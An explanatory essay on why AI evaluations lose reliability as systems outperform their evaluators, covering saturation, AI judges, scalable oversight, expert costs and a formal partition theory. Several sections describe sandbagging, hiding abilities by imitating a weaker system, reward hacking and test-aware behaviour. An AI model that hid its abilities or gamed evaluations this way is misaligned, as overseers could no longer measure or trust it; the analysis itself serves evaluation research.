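# Why evaluation breaks down as AI systems surpass their evaluators

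## What an evaluation needs from its evaluator

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Someone gives the system tasks, judges its answers and reports the result, usually as a number. Developers use these results to compare models and decide whether a new one is safe to release. Regulators rely on them too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, point out that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule.

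The evaluator is the person or AI system that sets the test, supplies the correct answers or judges the results. Until recently it was nearly always a human expert who could do the task better than the machine. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of medical software, which was considered effective if its recommendations matched those of experienced doctors. AI systems now outperform the experts on some tasks, and many researchers argue that test results become less trustworthy as that happens. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the evaluator does.

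### The parts of an evaluation

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, the model had to list the diseases that might explain it, and the answer key gave the correct diagnosis. Two hospital doctors separately graded each list from 0 (nothing close to the right disease) to 5 (the exact disease appears), then discussed the cases on which they differed. They scored o1-preview's list as including the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and its first suggestion as correct in 52%.

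A score like 78.3% could be poor or remarkable for a doctor, so it is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. In a second experiment, Brodeur and colleagues took 79 cases from a Boston emergency department and had two senior doctors diagnose the same patients as o1, the successor to o1-preview. Two other doctors graded all the lists of diagnoses without knowing which came from a person, and for more than 80% of the lists they said they could not tell. With only the information available when a patient arrives, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two doctors. Most earlier studies of language models in medicine had no such baseline, which Brodeur and colleagues think was justifiable while the systems did badly.

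Carro and colleagues distinguish two jobs that people often treat as one. An annotator writes the answer key before the test, and a grader marks the system's output afterwards. The jobs require different skills and can go wrong independently. In the journal cases, the correct diagnosis was already available, so the two graders only had to compare a list with it.

### Kinds of grading

A grader with an answer key needs much less expertise than whoever wrote the key. A doctor who has the confirmed diagnosis can mark a system that diagnoses better than she does, because recognising the correct diagnosis is easier than making it. She still needs some skill to decide whether a related disease counts as close, and the graders of the journal cases initially disagreed on 23 of the 143 lists even with the key. The method also requires questions with only one or a few right answers. Huyen notes that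 an open-ended question can have too many correct responses to list.

Questions about how to treat a patient often have no answer key, so the evaluator has to rely on expert judgement. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases about managing a patient, and two doctors marked the answers with rubrics from an earlier study. A rubric sets out what a good answer should contain, but the doctor must still recognise good reasoning she has not seen before. She must also notice what is wrong or missing in an answer that reads well, which is harder. Huyen writes that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics.

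Evaluators can grade computer code automatically by running it. HumanEval, a benchmark from OpenAI, pairs each programming problem with test cases, which are inputs with their correct outputs. The model gets k attempts at a problem and solves it if any attempt passes all the test cases. The score, pass@k, is the share of problems solved. Suppose the medical system writes a program that reads blood results and flags kidney failure. The doctor can test the program without understanding it, but she has to supply cases for which she knows the right result. These need to include unusual patients, because a program can pass every case she wrote and fail on one she forgot.

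Similarly, when a real-world result can show whether an answer is right, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis, the evaluator's skill lies in choosing what to measure. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur points out that a model might name the right disease but also recommend needless tests that could harm the patient. Grading only the diagnosis would miss those tests.

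An AI model used as a judge can grade quickly and cheaply, but a person still has to write down what it should look for, and the wording matters. Huyen compares three software tools that mark "faithfulness", meaning how closely an answer keeps to its source. MLflow marks it from 1 to 5, Ragas gives 0 or 1, and LlamaIndex answers yes or no, each under different instructions, so their results are not comparable. Someone also has to check the judge against marks they trust. In a 2023 experiment that Huyen cites, GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time, while the human graders agreed with one another 81% of the time. That agreement is reassuring only where the human marks are reliable. A doctor can check an AI judge on ordinary cases, but to learn whether it also marks rare diseases properly, she would have to mark some rare diseases herself. AI judges also make errors such as favouring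 their own answers, and Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same model family as the system being tested.

In a head-to-head comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The doctor only has to tell which diagnosis is better, so she needs neither a key nor a scale. But she learns less, because a ranking does not show whether either system is any good, and one system wins even if both miss the disease.

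### Easy tests and limited evaluators

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. One of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments came close to this. On a ten-point scale for written reasoning, o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. Even a much better model could get full marks on only two more. Agreement between graders also means less when scores are near the maximum. Two doctors who marked the further tests that o1-preview proposed for each patient agreed on 113 of 132 plans, but a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.28, because nearly all the plans earned the same mark.

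Burden (2024) concludes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Two systems that both score 99% on a saturated benchmark may differ greatly in ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). The usual response is to build a harder test. GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, saturated in about a year, and its successor SuperGLUE appeared in 2019.

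A harder test helps only if the evaluator can write it and mark it. Suppose a doctor is marking diagnoses for two patients whose files look the same to her, although one has disease A and the other has disease B. Whatever rule she uses, she will accept the same answers for both. The acceptable answers differ, so for at least one of the patients she will accept a wrong diagnosis or reject a right one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes this limit. If G(s) is the set of acceptable answers for case s, an evaluator can grade a test only if G(s) = G(s′) for every pair of cases s and s′ that the evaluator cannot tell apart.

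A pass from an evaluator who can't make the distinctions a task requires looks exactly like a pass from one who can, as Mahran observes, so nothing alerts the doctor to the problem. Harder cases test the system more but don't improve her ability to tell patients apart. A sharper evaluator would help, as would several with different blind spots, such as a neurologist and a cardiologist marking together. This problem is still connected to saturation, because someone has to write the harder questions that fix it, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that those questions depend on expert judgement and that hiring more annotators doesn't necessarily supply it.

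An experiment with saturated tests shows both problems. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions kept only the questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly. An AI judge then compared, in pairs, the full records of newer models' correct solutions to those questions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. So the easy questions still held information that a good enough judge could extract. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The judges may have reached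 their limit, though the researchers describe the result as a failure to generalise to a new kind of model. It is not obvious how to tell the two explanations apart.

### Lower and upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can provide evidence that a system can do at least a certain amount (a lower bound), but cannot, with present methods, provide evidence that it can do no more than a certain amount (an upper bound). If a system works out a rare disease from a patient's file, it is able to do so, even if it fails on later attempts.

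A pass shows that a system has an ability only if certain conditions are met. The doctor must mark the answer correctly, or the result will show an ability the system lacks. The system must also have worked the answer out rather than recalled it. Because o1-preview's training data might have included some of the journal cases, Brodeur and colleagues compared its scores on cases from before and after that data ended. The model scored 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Success on a test also may not carry over to a hospital, where the cases come from a different pool.

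A failed test is weaker evidence because it has many possible causes. The system may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have asked badly. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and further training to bring out what a system can do, and it can change results enormously. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original 5% was far from an upper bound on the model's ability.

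A system might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training on worked examples may reveal the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires people to have examples, and none exist for abilities beyond any human's. Mahran's theory explains why a system can hide an ability but not fake one. A system that can tell two diseases apart can always answer as if it could not, but one that cannot must give the same answer for both, and a doctor who knows the difference will catch it. Thorough testing therefore establishes a minimum for the system's ability but not a maximum. Mahran's result covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well.

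A test that fails to elicit a dangerous ability is still useful evidence, but its weight depends on the danger. If the concern is that criminals will misuse a model, the evaluator only has to be better than the criminals at eliciting its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, though they doubt that current evaluations achieve it. If the concern is that the system will act on its own, the evaluator has to be better than the system itself at eliciting those abilities.

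### The capability gap

The capability gap is how far the evaluated system's ability on a task exceeds the evaluator's. It depends on both the task and the evaluator, so a model can be well ahead of its evaluators in one field and behind them in another. The gap varies even within medicine. On the five management cases, o1-preview scored 49 percentage points above doctors who had only conventional resources. On six older diagnostic cases, its lead over such doctors was about 20 points, but the margin of error included zero. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* studied hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. Both language models outscored the physicians on prognosis but scored below them on the current diagnosis, where GPT-5.1 tended to list the correct disease as an alternative instead of the main diagnosis.

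A large gap in ability between a system and its evaluator undermines an evaluation when the verdict depends on the evaluator's own understanding. But a doctor who has the biopsy result can grade a system that is far better than she is, just as anyone can see who won a game of Go.

Researchers have worked on this problem for a decade under the name scalable oversight. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) treated it as a shortage of the judge's time. They imagined an office-cleaning robot whose user could judge its work well given a few hours, but could not do this for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals such as visible dirt. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, focused on the judge's competence. GPT-3 had absorbed so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers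 on Reddit, and Cotra asked how people who know less than the model could tell whether it was doing its best. Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which means choosing a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looking for ways to help the less able group reach the judgements of the more able one. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, built on this and defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. Sandwiching also needs experts who are still better than the model. Cotra was "very unsure" how anyone would check a system that beats all humans at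 something like picking stocks, and guessed that whatever had worked with the experts present would probably go on working without them.

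## The argument that measurement degrades with the gap

The case for distrusting tests of systems that have overtaken their evaluators comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. To score a system, an evaluator must set questions that separate stronger systems from weaker ones, and must tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. Evaluators do this with their own ability at the task.
3. The further a system's ability exceeds the evaluator's, the more often its answers turn on distinctions that the evaluator cannot make.
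4. Evaluators do not improve fast enough to keep up, even with help from tools and other AI systems.
5. Therefore, the wider the capability gap, the less a score reveals about what the system can do.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of scoring. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, and each could be true of one task and false of another. For example, premise 2 is false for a doctor who grades diagnoses against biopsy results, because she is not relying on her own skill at diagnosis.

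Some versions of the argument assume premise 4. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model how AI systems exploit gaps in their evaluations. They assume that evaluation covers no more aspects of a system's work as the system becomes more capable, because more capable systems produce more complicated work. They call this assumption "plausible but not undeniable" and draw only conjectures from it.

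Wang and Huang's proof concerns tools. An AI agent with T tools can go wrong in how it uses each tool and in how it combines them, so they assume there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 things to check, where α is the share of pairs that interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these things that can be checked falls towards zero. The proof assumes that each interacting pair needs its own check, which takes some minimum amount of resources. An evaluator could avoid these separate checks by looking only at whether the final result works, but Wang and Huang reply that a single score lets the agent neglect anything the score doesn't measure.

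### Measures anchored to human experts

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim makes the argument with a thought experiment about chess. In 1970, researchers could have measured a chess program by asking grandmasters to grade its moves. The grades would have ranked programs correctly for decades, because grandmasters knew better moves than any program did. By the late 1990s the grades would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred no longer always won. A decade later, programs were better than every human, and the grades would have been meaningless because grandmasters mark down unfamiliar moves whether they are blunders or improvements.

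Manheim thinks most evaluation has this form. Its measures are "anchored to humans", so they work up to about the level of the best experts and then stop working. Once a test is saturated, the score cannot show how far the system has passed the experts. Where the experts are far from perfect, a better answer can lower the score. Manheim imagines an AI system that detects a cancer on a scan where no human can see one. If doctors' readings are the answer key, the system scores lower than one that misses the cancer. Someone could find out that the system was right by checking which patients later fell ill, though Manheim doubts anyone would.

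Norwegian researchers have done something close to this. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI models over about 130,000 screening examinations from 2008 to 2018. They selected 61 women with breast cancer for whom at least one model had placed the mammograms from both two and four years before diagnosis in the riskiest 10%. On the mammograms from four years before, one model had marked the place where the cancer later appeared in 26 of its 43 cases, and the other in 27 of 47. Two radiologists who knew where the cancer had appeared reviewed these images and rated 23 of the 26 and 24 of the 27 as showing nothing, or nothing specific enough to make calling the woman back likely.

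If the radiologists' judgments had been the standard, most of those marks would have counted as false alarms. But the researchers looked only at women who did develop cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues estimate that about 93% of the mammograms in the riskiest 10% are not cancer cases, so a radiologist who dismisses a mark on a normal-looking image is usually right. The system's correct marks look the same to her as its many wrong ones, and she has to wait years to find out which were correct.

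Manheim's treatment example is harder still to evaluate. Suppose an AI system correctly recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient. If they refuse to prescribe it, there is no outcome to observe, so waiting does not help as it does with a hidden cancer, which eventually becomes apparent whatever the doctor thought of the scan.

### The post-comprehension regime

Manheim is mostly concerned with answers. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, apply the argument to every part of a test. They define the "post-comprehension regime" as a situation in which current benchmarking methods cannot measure any significant improvement in the leading language models. One or more of these conditions then holds:

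- People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier of what models can do.
- Correct answers are unavailable, because people cannot verify even an answer that a model proposes.
- People cannot grade an answer as a whole.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

The condition about difficulty is the least obvious. Every model may fail a problem because the problem needs a new idea, leaves something out of its wording, or has no solution. A person often has to come close to solving the problem to tell which reason applies.

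A field can meet one of these conditions and still be measurable. For example, if difficulty labels became useless but the answer keys remained sound, ordinary scoring would still work. Marro and colleagues give reasons to expect all four conditions, and their main evidence is how quickly mathematics benchmarks have saturated. Models needed about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems from 2021, while Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of the American competition AIME when they were new. Saturation shows that the existing questions have become too easy, but it is weaker evidence that nobody can write harder ones.

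Marro and colleagues also doubt that tools will solve the evaluator's problem, because someone has to operate the tool correctly and interpret its output, and this becomes a burden in itself as solutions get longer. Their discussion of formal proof is less convincing. They rightly point out that a proof can be valid while the formal statement it proves is not the one people meant. But they also claim that if an AI system's formal proof is too long for people to inspect, people must trust the system that wrote it. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step regardless of the proof's length or author, so people need to trust only the checker and the formal statement.

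### Mahran's partition theory

Manheim and Marro and colleagues argue from examples and trends, which leaves open whether a cleverer test could avoid the problem. Mahran's partition theory, published in October 2026, addresses this question with a proof.

In this theory, an agent is anything that takes inputs and gives replies, so the evaluator and the system are both agents. An agent's partition sorts all possible inputs into groups, with two inputs in the same group if the agent cannot tell them apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's groups. Sometimes neither is sharper, because each makes a distinction that the other misses.

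Mahran's one axiom is that the only thing about an input that affects an agent's reply is the group the input falls in. An agent must therefore treat any two inputs in the same group alike, whether it is answering a question or marking someone else's answer. Mahran describes this as judgement being bounded by perception.

A doctor might be able to see only whether each of four scans contains a shadow, while the system she is testing can tell all four apart.

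| Scan | Patient's condition | What the doctor sees | Doctor's answer to "Is it cancer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | Clear | No |
| 2 | Early cancer | Clear | No |
| 3 | Harmless cyst | Shadow | Yes |
| 4 | Advanced cancer | Shadow | Yes |

In this small example of Manheim's problem, the doctor's partition has two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If she marks systems against her own answers, a system that gets every patient right scores 50%, because she rejects its answers on scans 2 and 3. A system that sees only shadows, as she does, can score 100% while being wrong about half the patients.

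The system that can tell all four scans apart could also score 100% by working out which scans look alike to the doctor and answering as though it saw no more than she does. Mahran calls this emulation from above. A system at least as sharp as its evaluator can pass every test she can grade, as long as each question has at least one acceptable answer.

Systems have a harder time concealing where they fall short. Suppose another system confuses scans 2 and 3. It has to give both the same reply, so if no reply is acceptable for both, it fails on at least one. Mahran calls this detection from below. The failure shows only that confusion, not that the system is weaker overall, since it may be able to tell scan 1 from scan 2, which the doctor cannot do.

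Mahran defines the echo test to find out how much any test could reveal. The evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply she cannot distinguish from it. If the doctor sends scan 2, she accepts either scan 1 or scan 2. Assuming that each group of items the evaluator cannot tell apart contains something the system could send back, Mahran proves that any system sharp enough to pass this test on every input is sharp enough to pass every other test the evaluator can grade. So no other test she can grade would reveal more about what the system can distinguish.

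Suppose the system that can tell all four scans apart returns scan 1 whenever it receives scan 1 or 2, and scan 3 whenever it receives scan 3 or 4. It always passes, but a system that sees only shadows can send the same replies, so the doctor can't tell the two systems apart. There are 15 ways to sort four scans into groups. A pass rules out 11 of them and leaves four: the doctor's own sorting, the one that separates all four scans, and two in between.

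If an evaluator tries every input, a pass proves that the system is at least as sharp as she is, meaning that it can distinguish at least as much as she can. A pass doesn't show whether the system is sharper, or by how much.

Better prompts for the system do not change this, because the doctor still interprets its replies using the same two groups. Adding an evaluator who can make a distinction the doctor cannot would help. Suppose the doctor is joined by a pathologist who can tell cancerous tissue from non-cancerous tissue but cannot see shadows. Together they can separate all four scans, so a system that passes their joint echo test must also separate all four, and only one of the 15 sortings remains possible. A second doctor who also saw only shadows would not rule out any more sortings.

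Even together, the doctor and the pathologist cannot expose a system that hides what it knows. If it keeps returning scans 1 and 3, it now fails on scans 2 and 4, but so does a system that really sees only shadows. And to certify that the two evaluators are sharp enough, someone would need a still sharper evaluator, who would have to be certified in the same way.

Elicitation can raise a result up to the evaluator's limit, but Mahran claims it cannot move that limit. Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited far more software flaws once it had better tools, is consistent with this claim. The evaluators could recognise a successful attack from the start, and the original test had brought out less than they could certify. Mahran therefore predicts that more elicitation will not make concealment easier to detect but that improving the evaluator can, and leaves this prediction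 for others to test.

The theory shows that there is a limit at the evaluator's own sharpness, but not that measurement gets steadily worse beyond it. A system that makes one more distinction than the doctor and a system that makes a thousand more can pass her tests in the same way. To conclude that scores become less reliable as the gap widens, the original argument still needs premise 3, that abler systems' answers depend more and more often on distinctions the evaluator misses. Only experiments can settle that premise.

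### What the theory assumes

Mahran's agents have no memory and always give the same reply to the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Mahran counts the random seed, the number that fixes those choices, as part of the input. If the evaluator cannot hold the seed fixed, a system that confuses two scans might pass by luck. Its replies to both scans come from the same distribution, so if it passes on one with probability λ, it passes on the other with probability at most 1 − λ. The chance of passing on both is at most λ(1 − λ), which never exceeds 1/4. If the evaluator sends each scan m times, the chance of passing every time is at most (1/4)^m, or 1/64 for three repetitions. Randomness is thus manageable, but memory is a bigger omission because the theory does not cover agents that keep notes from one task to the next.

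The theory covers only the ability to make distinctions, and this limit matters more for language models than for doctors. A system that copies its input word for word passes the echo test without understanding anything, and by Mahran's definition it has the sharpest partition possible. Most language models can copy a prompt, so they rarely count as less sharp than their evaluators. When such a model gets a diagnosis wrong, the cause is a lack of competence, which the theory does not model. Detection from below, the reassuring half of the result, therefore rarely applies to these models. To measure competence, Mahran suggests asking for a paraphrase instead of a copy.

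For emulation from above, Mahran proves that a set of replies exists that would hide the system's extra sharpness, but not that the system could compute them. To imitate a weaker system exactly, it would need to know how that system behaves and have a reason to imitate it. So "never a ceiling" means that the evaluator cannot rule out hidden sharpness by logic alone. She may still have good grounds for thinking that a particular system is not hiding anything.

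Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result can reveal. Suppose a system receives 520 harmful requests and complies with none. This shifts the odds almost fourteenfold towards a compliance rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, but only 1.3-fold towards 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Even a clean result on 100,000 requests cannot double the odds in favour of the lower of two such rates, one half the other, once the higher is below about 1 in 70,000. So a test can put a ceiling on how often a system does something fairly common, if the trials are roughly independent and the system is not adjusting its behaviour because it has recognised the test. It does not show that the system is unable to do it. Kaur also finds, as Mahran does, that sharper detection is more efficient than more questions. If a procedure elicits harm from 90% of unsafe systems and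 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do when the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%.

Finally, the theory assumes that an evaluator either can or cannot tell two things apart, but real perception comes in degrees. A radiologist may do slightly better than chance on very faint shadows, so many radiologists, or many looks, might recover information that would be unrecoverable under an exact partition. Mahran leaves open whether the results hold in this case. The guarantees also require the evaluator to try every input, or at least every pair that the system confuses. That is easy with four scans but impossible with all the patient files a hospital might see, so in practice even the floor is uncertain.

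### Where an outside check exists

A biopsy puts scans 1 and 2 in different groups even though nobody sees anything new on the scans. In Mahran's terms, the biopsy is an additional observer. Manheim accepts that measurement still works in fields with checks like this, such as competitive games, mathematics that people can prove, and tasks with measurable outcomes. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* adds optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster. Timing the program works just as well after the AI system has beaten the best human programmer, so the test does not saturate at the human baseline.

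However, an outside check covers only what it measures. Manheim's example is self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers. The cars must keep to the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. The accident count shows that the cars are better than people, but not how much better.

In some fields, people can confirm that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Even when nobody can follow a fifty-page argument, a person can often confirm that a particular counterexample refutes one of its steps. Marro and colleagues call such fields "witness-admitting" and build a testing protocol on them. A confirmed error proves that the answer is wrong, but the answer may still be wrong if nobody finds an error.

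The evaluator may not need to know the right answer either, which weakens premise 2. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer, with one specialist for each option. A cardiologist who cannot name the disease may still be sure that it is not a heart condition. Suppose each question has K options and the specialists rule out one wrong option at random. A system that answers wrongly has picked that option with probability 1/(K − 1). If its accuracy is a, the specialists rule out its answer in (1 − a)/(K − 1) of cases, and the evaluator can solve for a. With four options and 10% of answers ruled out, the accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. This is consistent with Mahran's theory, because the specialists together can make every distinction the question requires. The method fails if the right answer lies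 outside all of their fields, or if they are confidently wrong about their own.

The argument is strongest where correctness is a matter of judgement and no outside evidence can contradict the evaluators. People then usually rely on agreement among experts, which can mislead. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had 15 experts predict which of two versions of a web page had done better in real trials with visitors. The experts agreed with one another well beyond chance, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their predictions were no more accurate than guessing. Dooskin could discover this because the trial results were on record, which would not be possible for, say, a medical treatment that nobody prescribes.

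## The shrinking pool of people who can set and mark the tests

Premise 4 of the argument, that evaluators do not improve fast enough to keep up, depends partly on how many evaluators there are. Most doctors can mark a diagnosis of pneumonia. Marking a question about an inherited kidney disease takes a kidney specialist, and marking one about the treatment of a rare form of it may take somebody who has seen several such patients. As AI systems master the common cases, the questions that still distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones are those that few people can write or mark.

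### Who can write a hard question

*The Benchmark Ceiling* models this economically. A question best separates strong systems from weak ones when its difficulty, θ, is close to the ability of the best systems, c. The model values each question at φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where φ peaks when θ equals c, and z rises from 0 to 1 as the question leaks or developers tune their systems to it. As c rises, old questions lose value and somebody has to write harder ones. The model assumes that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, so maintaining a test becomes ever more expensive.

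A good question-writer needs deep knowledge of the subject, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, a sense of how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. Few people have all four. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred excellent ones, because the larger group would mostly write questions that the best systems can already answer.

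*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) gives a different list of skills: subject knowledge, machine learning engineering, statistics and software operation. A team can divide these up. For example, a kidney specialist can decide what counts as a right answer while an engineer writes the scoring program.

People who write test questions without a good sense of how AI systems fail can also partly make up for it by trying the questions out on those systems. The First Proof project tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors tested their candidate problems on several leading models and dropped two. One model had immediately reduced one problem to a published result, and an AI search had found a reference that made the other easy.

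Subject knowledge is much harder to replace. The organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each of the ten problems, using lists that the problems' authors suggested. One referee complained that an answer did not cite "mine", referring to a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Another wrote that only the "limited number of experts" in the area could understand an answer on von Neumann algebras. Contributors also had to promise not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026, which excludes anyone those companies have already hired.

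Selecting experts also requires experts. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks, required each candidate expert to pass an examination and complete a trial task, which a senior specialist then reviewed. The people best able to write hard questions therefore spend some of their time choosing and checking other experts.

### What the work costs

GPQA, a set of science questions written by specialists, cost around $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Human baselines for long tasks can cost far more. If two people attempt each of 50 tasks, and each attempt takes 32 hours, the baselines require 3,200 hours of work. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has assumed a rate of $150 an hour for specialist work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate the baselines would cost $480,000. Rarer specialists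 charge more, and recruiting them and checking their work adds to the cost, so the total could easily pass a million dollars, not including the cost of the tasks themselves.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* reports pay data from micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

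This supports the claim that harder work costs more, but it cannot show that costs rise ever more steeply, because it compares only the top and bottom quarters. The platform also has a commercial interest in presenting its experts as scarce, and the paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

The number of hours experts work probably affects the cost of testing more than their hourly pay does. A 50% pay premium raises the cost of a baseline by half, while moving from one-hour to 32-hour tasks multiplies it by 32. Writing hard questions is also slow. Marro and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, reportedly took research mathematicians months of effort for a few hundred problems.

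Tests of professional work need many specialists even when no single task is extraordinary. HealthBench used 262 physicians to write 48,562 marking criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), which calls the cost of this approach prohibitive. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria, and the final benchmark kept only 406 of the tasks.

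Marking can cost far more than producing the answers. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the first batch, in February 2026, had no formal marking, and that the organisers found some of the AI proofs nearly impossible to vet. They have used referees since. In October, First Proof (2026) brought thirty referees together for two days to mark the answers of five systems. At $150 an hour and eight hours a day, their time would be worth $72,000, or $14,400 per system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced its ten answers for $36, about a four-hundredth of that. The real bill was probably smaller, because referees in the previous batch received only modest research funding. The October batch also gave negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution. According to *From Solvers to Research*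 (2026), this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the score.

First Proof gets some of its money from companies it tests, OpenAI and Anthropic, which set no conditions on how it uses their donations. *The Benchmark Ceiling* would predict that other funders are hard to find. Everyone benefits from a trustworthy test, but whoever pays for it captures only part of the benefit, so private producers spend less than the test is worth to society.

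Money cannot solve every problem with baselines. As *cyborg evals* points out, engineers who are used to AI now work more slowly without it, so their times cannot be compared with those of engineers a few years ago. METR reported in February 2026 that 30 to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

### Tests that age before they are finished

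Scarcity also makes tests slow to build. If only ten people are qualified to provide the 3,200 hours of baselines, each has to work eight full weeks, and the systems improve in the meantime. If their ability rises by g each month and a test takes T months to build, questions pitched at today's ability, c, will be gT too easy on release. To be most informative then, they should have a difficulty of c + gT, but fewer people can write questions that hard, and those people may need longer, which increases T.

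First Proof shows how short a test's useful life can be. In late April 2026, the contributors gave the ten problems of the second batch to several models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them. About five weeks later, four systems made formal attempts, and referees passed at least one answer for each of seven problems. AI progress in those weeks explains only part of the improvement, because the formal attempts also allowed up to 24 hours and included ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the contributors had left out in April because it was not available on terms that kept the problems private.

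By October, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported that a system named Ansatz had fully solved nine of the same ten problems and partly solved the other. The marking relied on AI assessment and comparison with published answers, with no new referees. Those answers had been online since June, although the system could not search the web.

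First Proof responds by writing small tests quickly and replacing them often. For its *Third Batch* (2026), it started collecting problems in August, tested systems in early October and published results on 14 October. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, but the batch still separated the systems. The best one solved nine, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and a system built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3 solved none. The next batch is due in January 2027. This pace is possible with ten problems and thirty volunteers or near-volunteers, but would be much harder for a test with thousands of medical questions.

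### When the experts disagree

Even when there are enough experts, they may disagree on the right mark. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, four experts marked 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their kappa was 0.42, which means they reached 42% of the possible agreement beyond what chance would produce.

If half the items deserve a pass, two experts would agree on 50% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean they agree on 71%. If their mistakes are also independent, each expert is right about 82% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A majority of four such experts, leaving out ties, would be right about 98% of the time. These assumptions predict about 24 ties in 190 items, close to the 26 that occurred.

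So experts who disagree can still be useful as a group if they make different mistakes, although using four of them for every item makes the shortage worse. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. The web-page experts in Dooskin's study agreed well beyond chance and still did no better than guessing. A crowd of less skilled markers can likewise settle a question only if they are usually right about it. If most of them hold the same misconception, adding more markers makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

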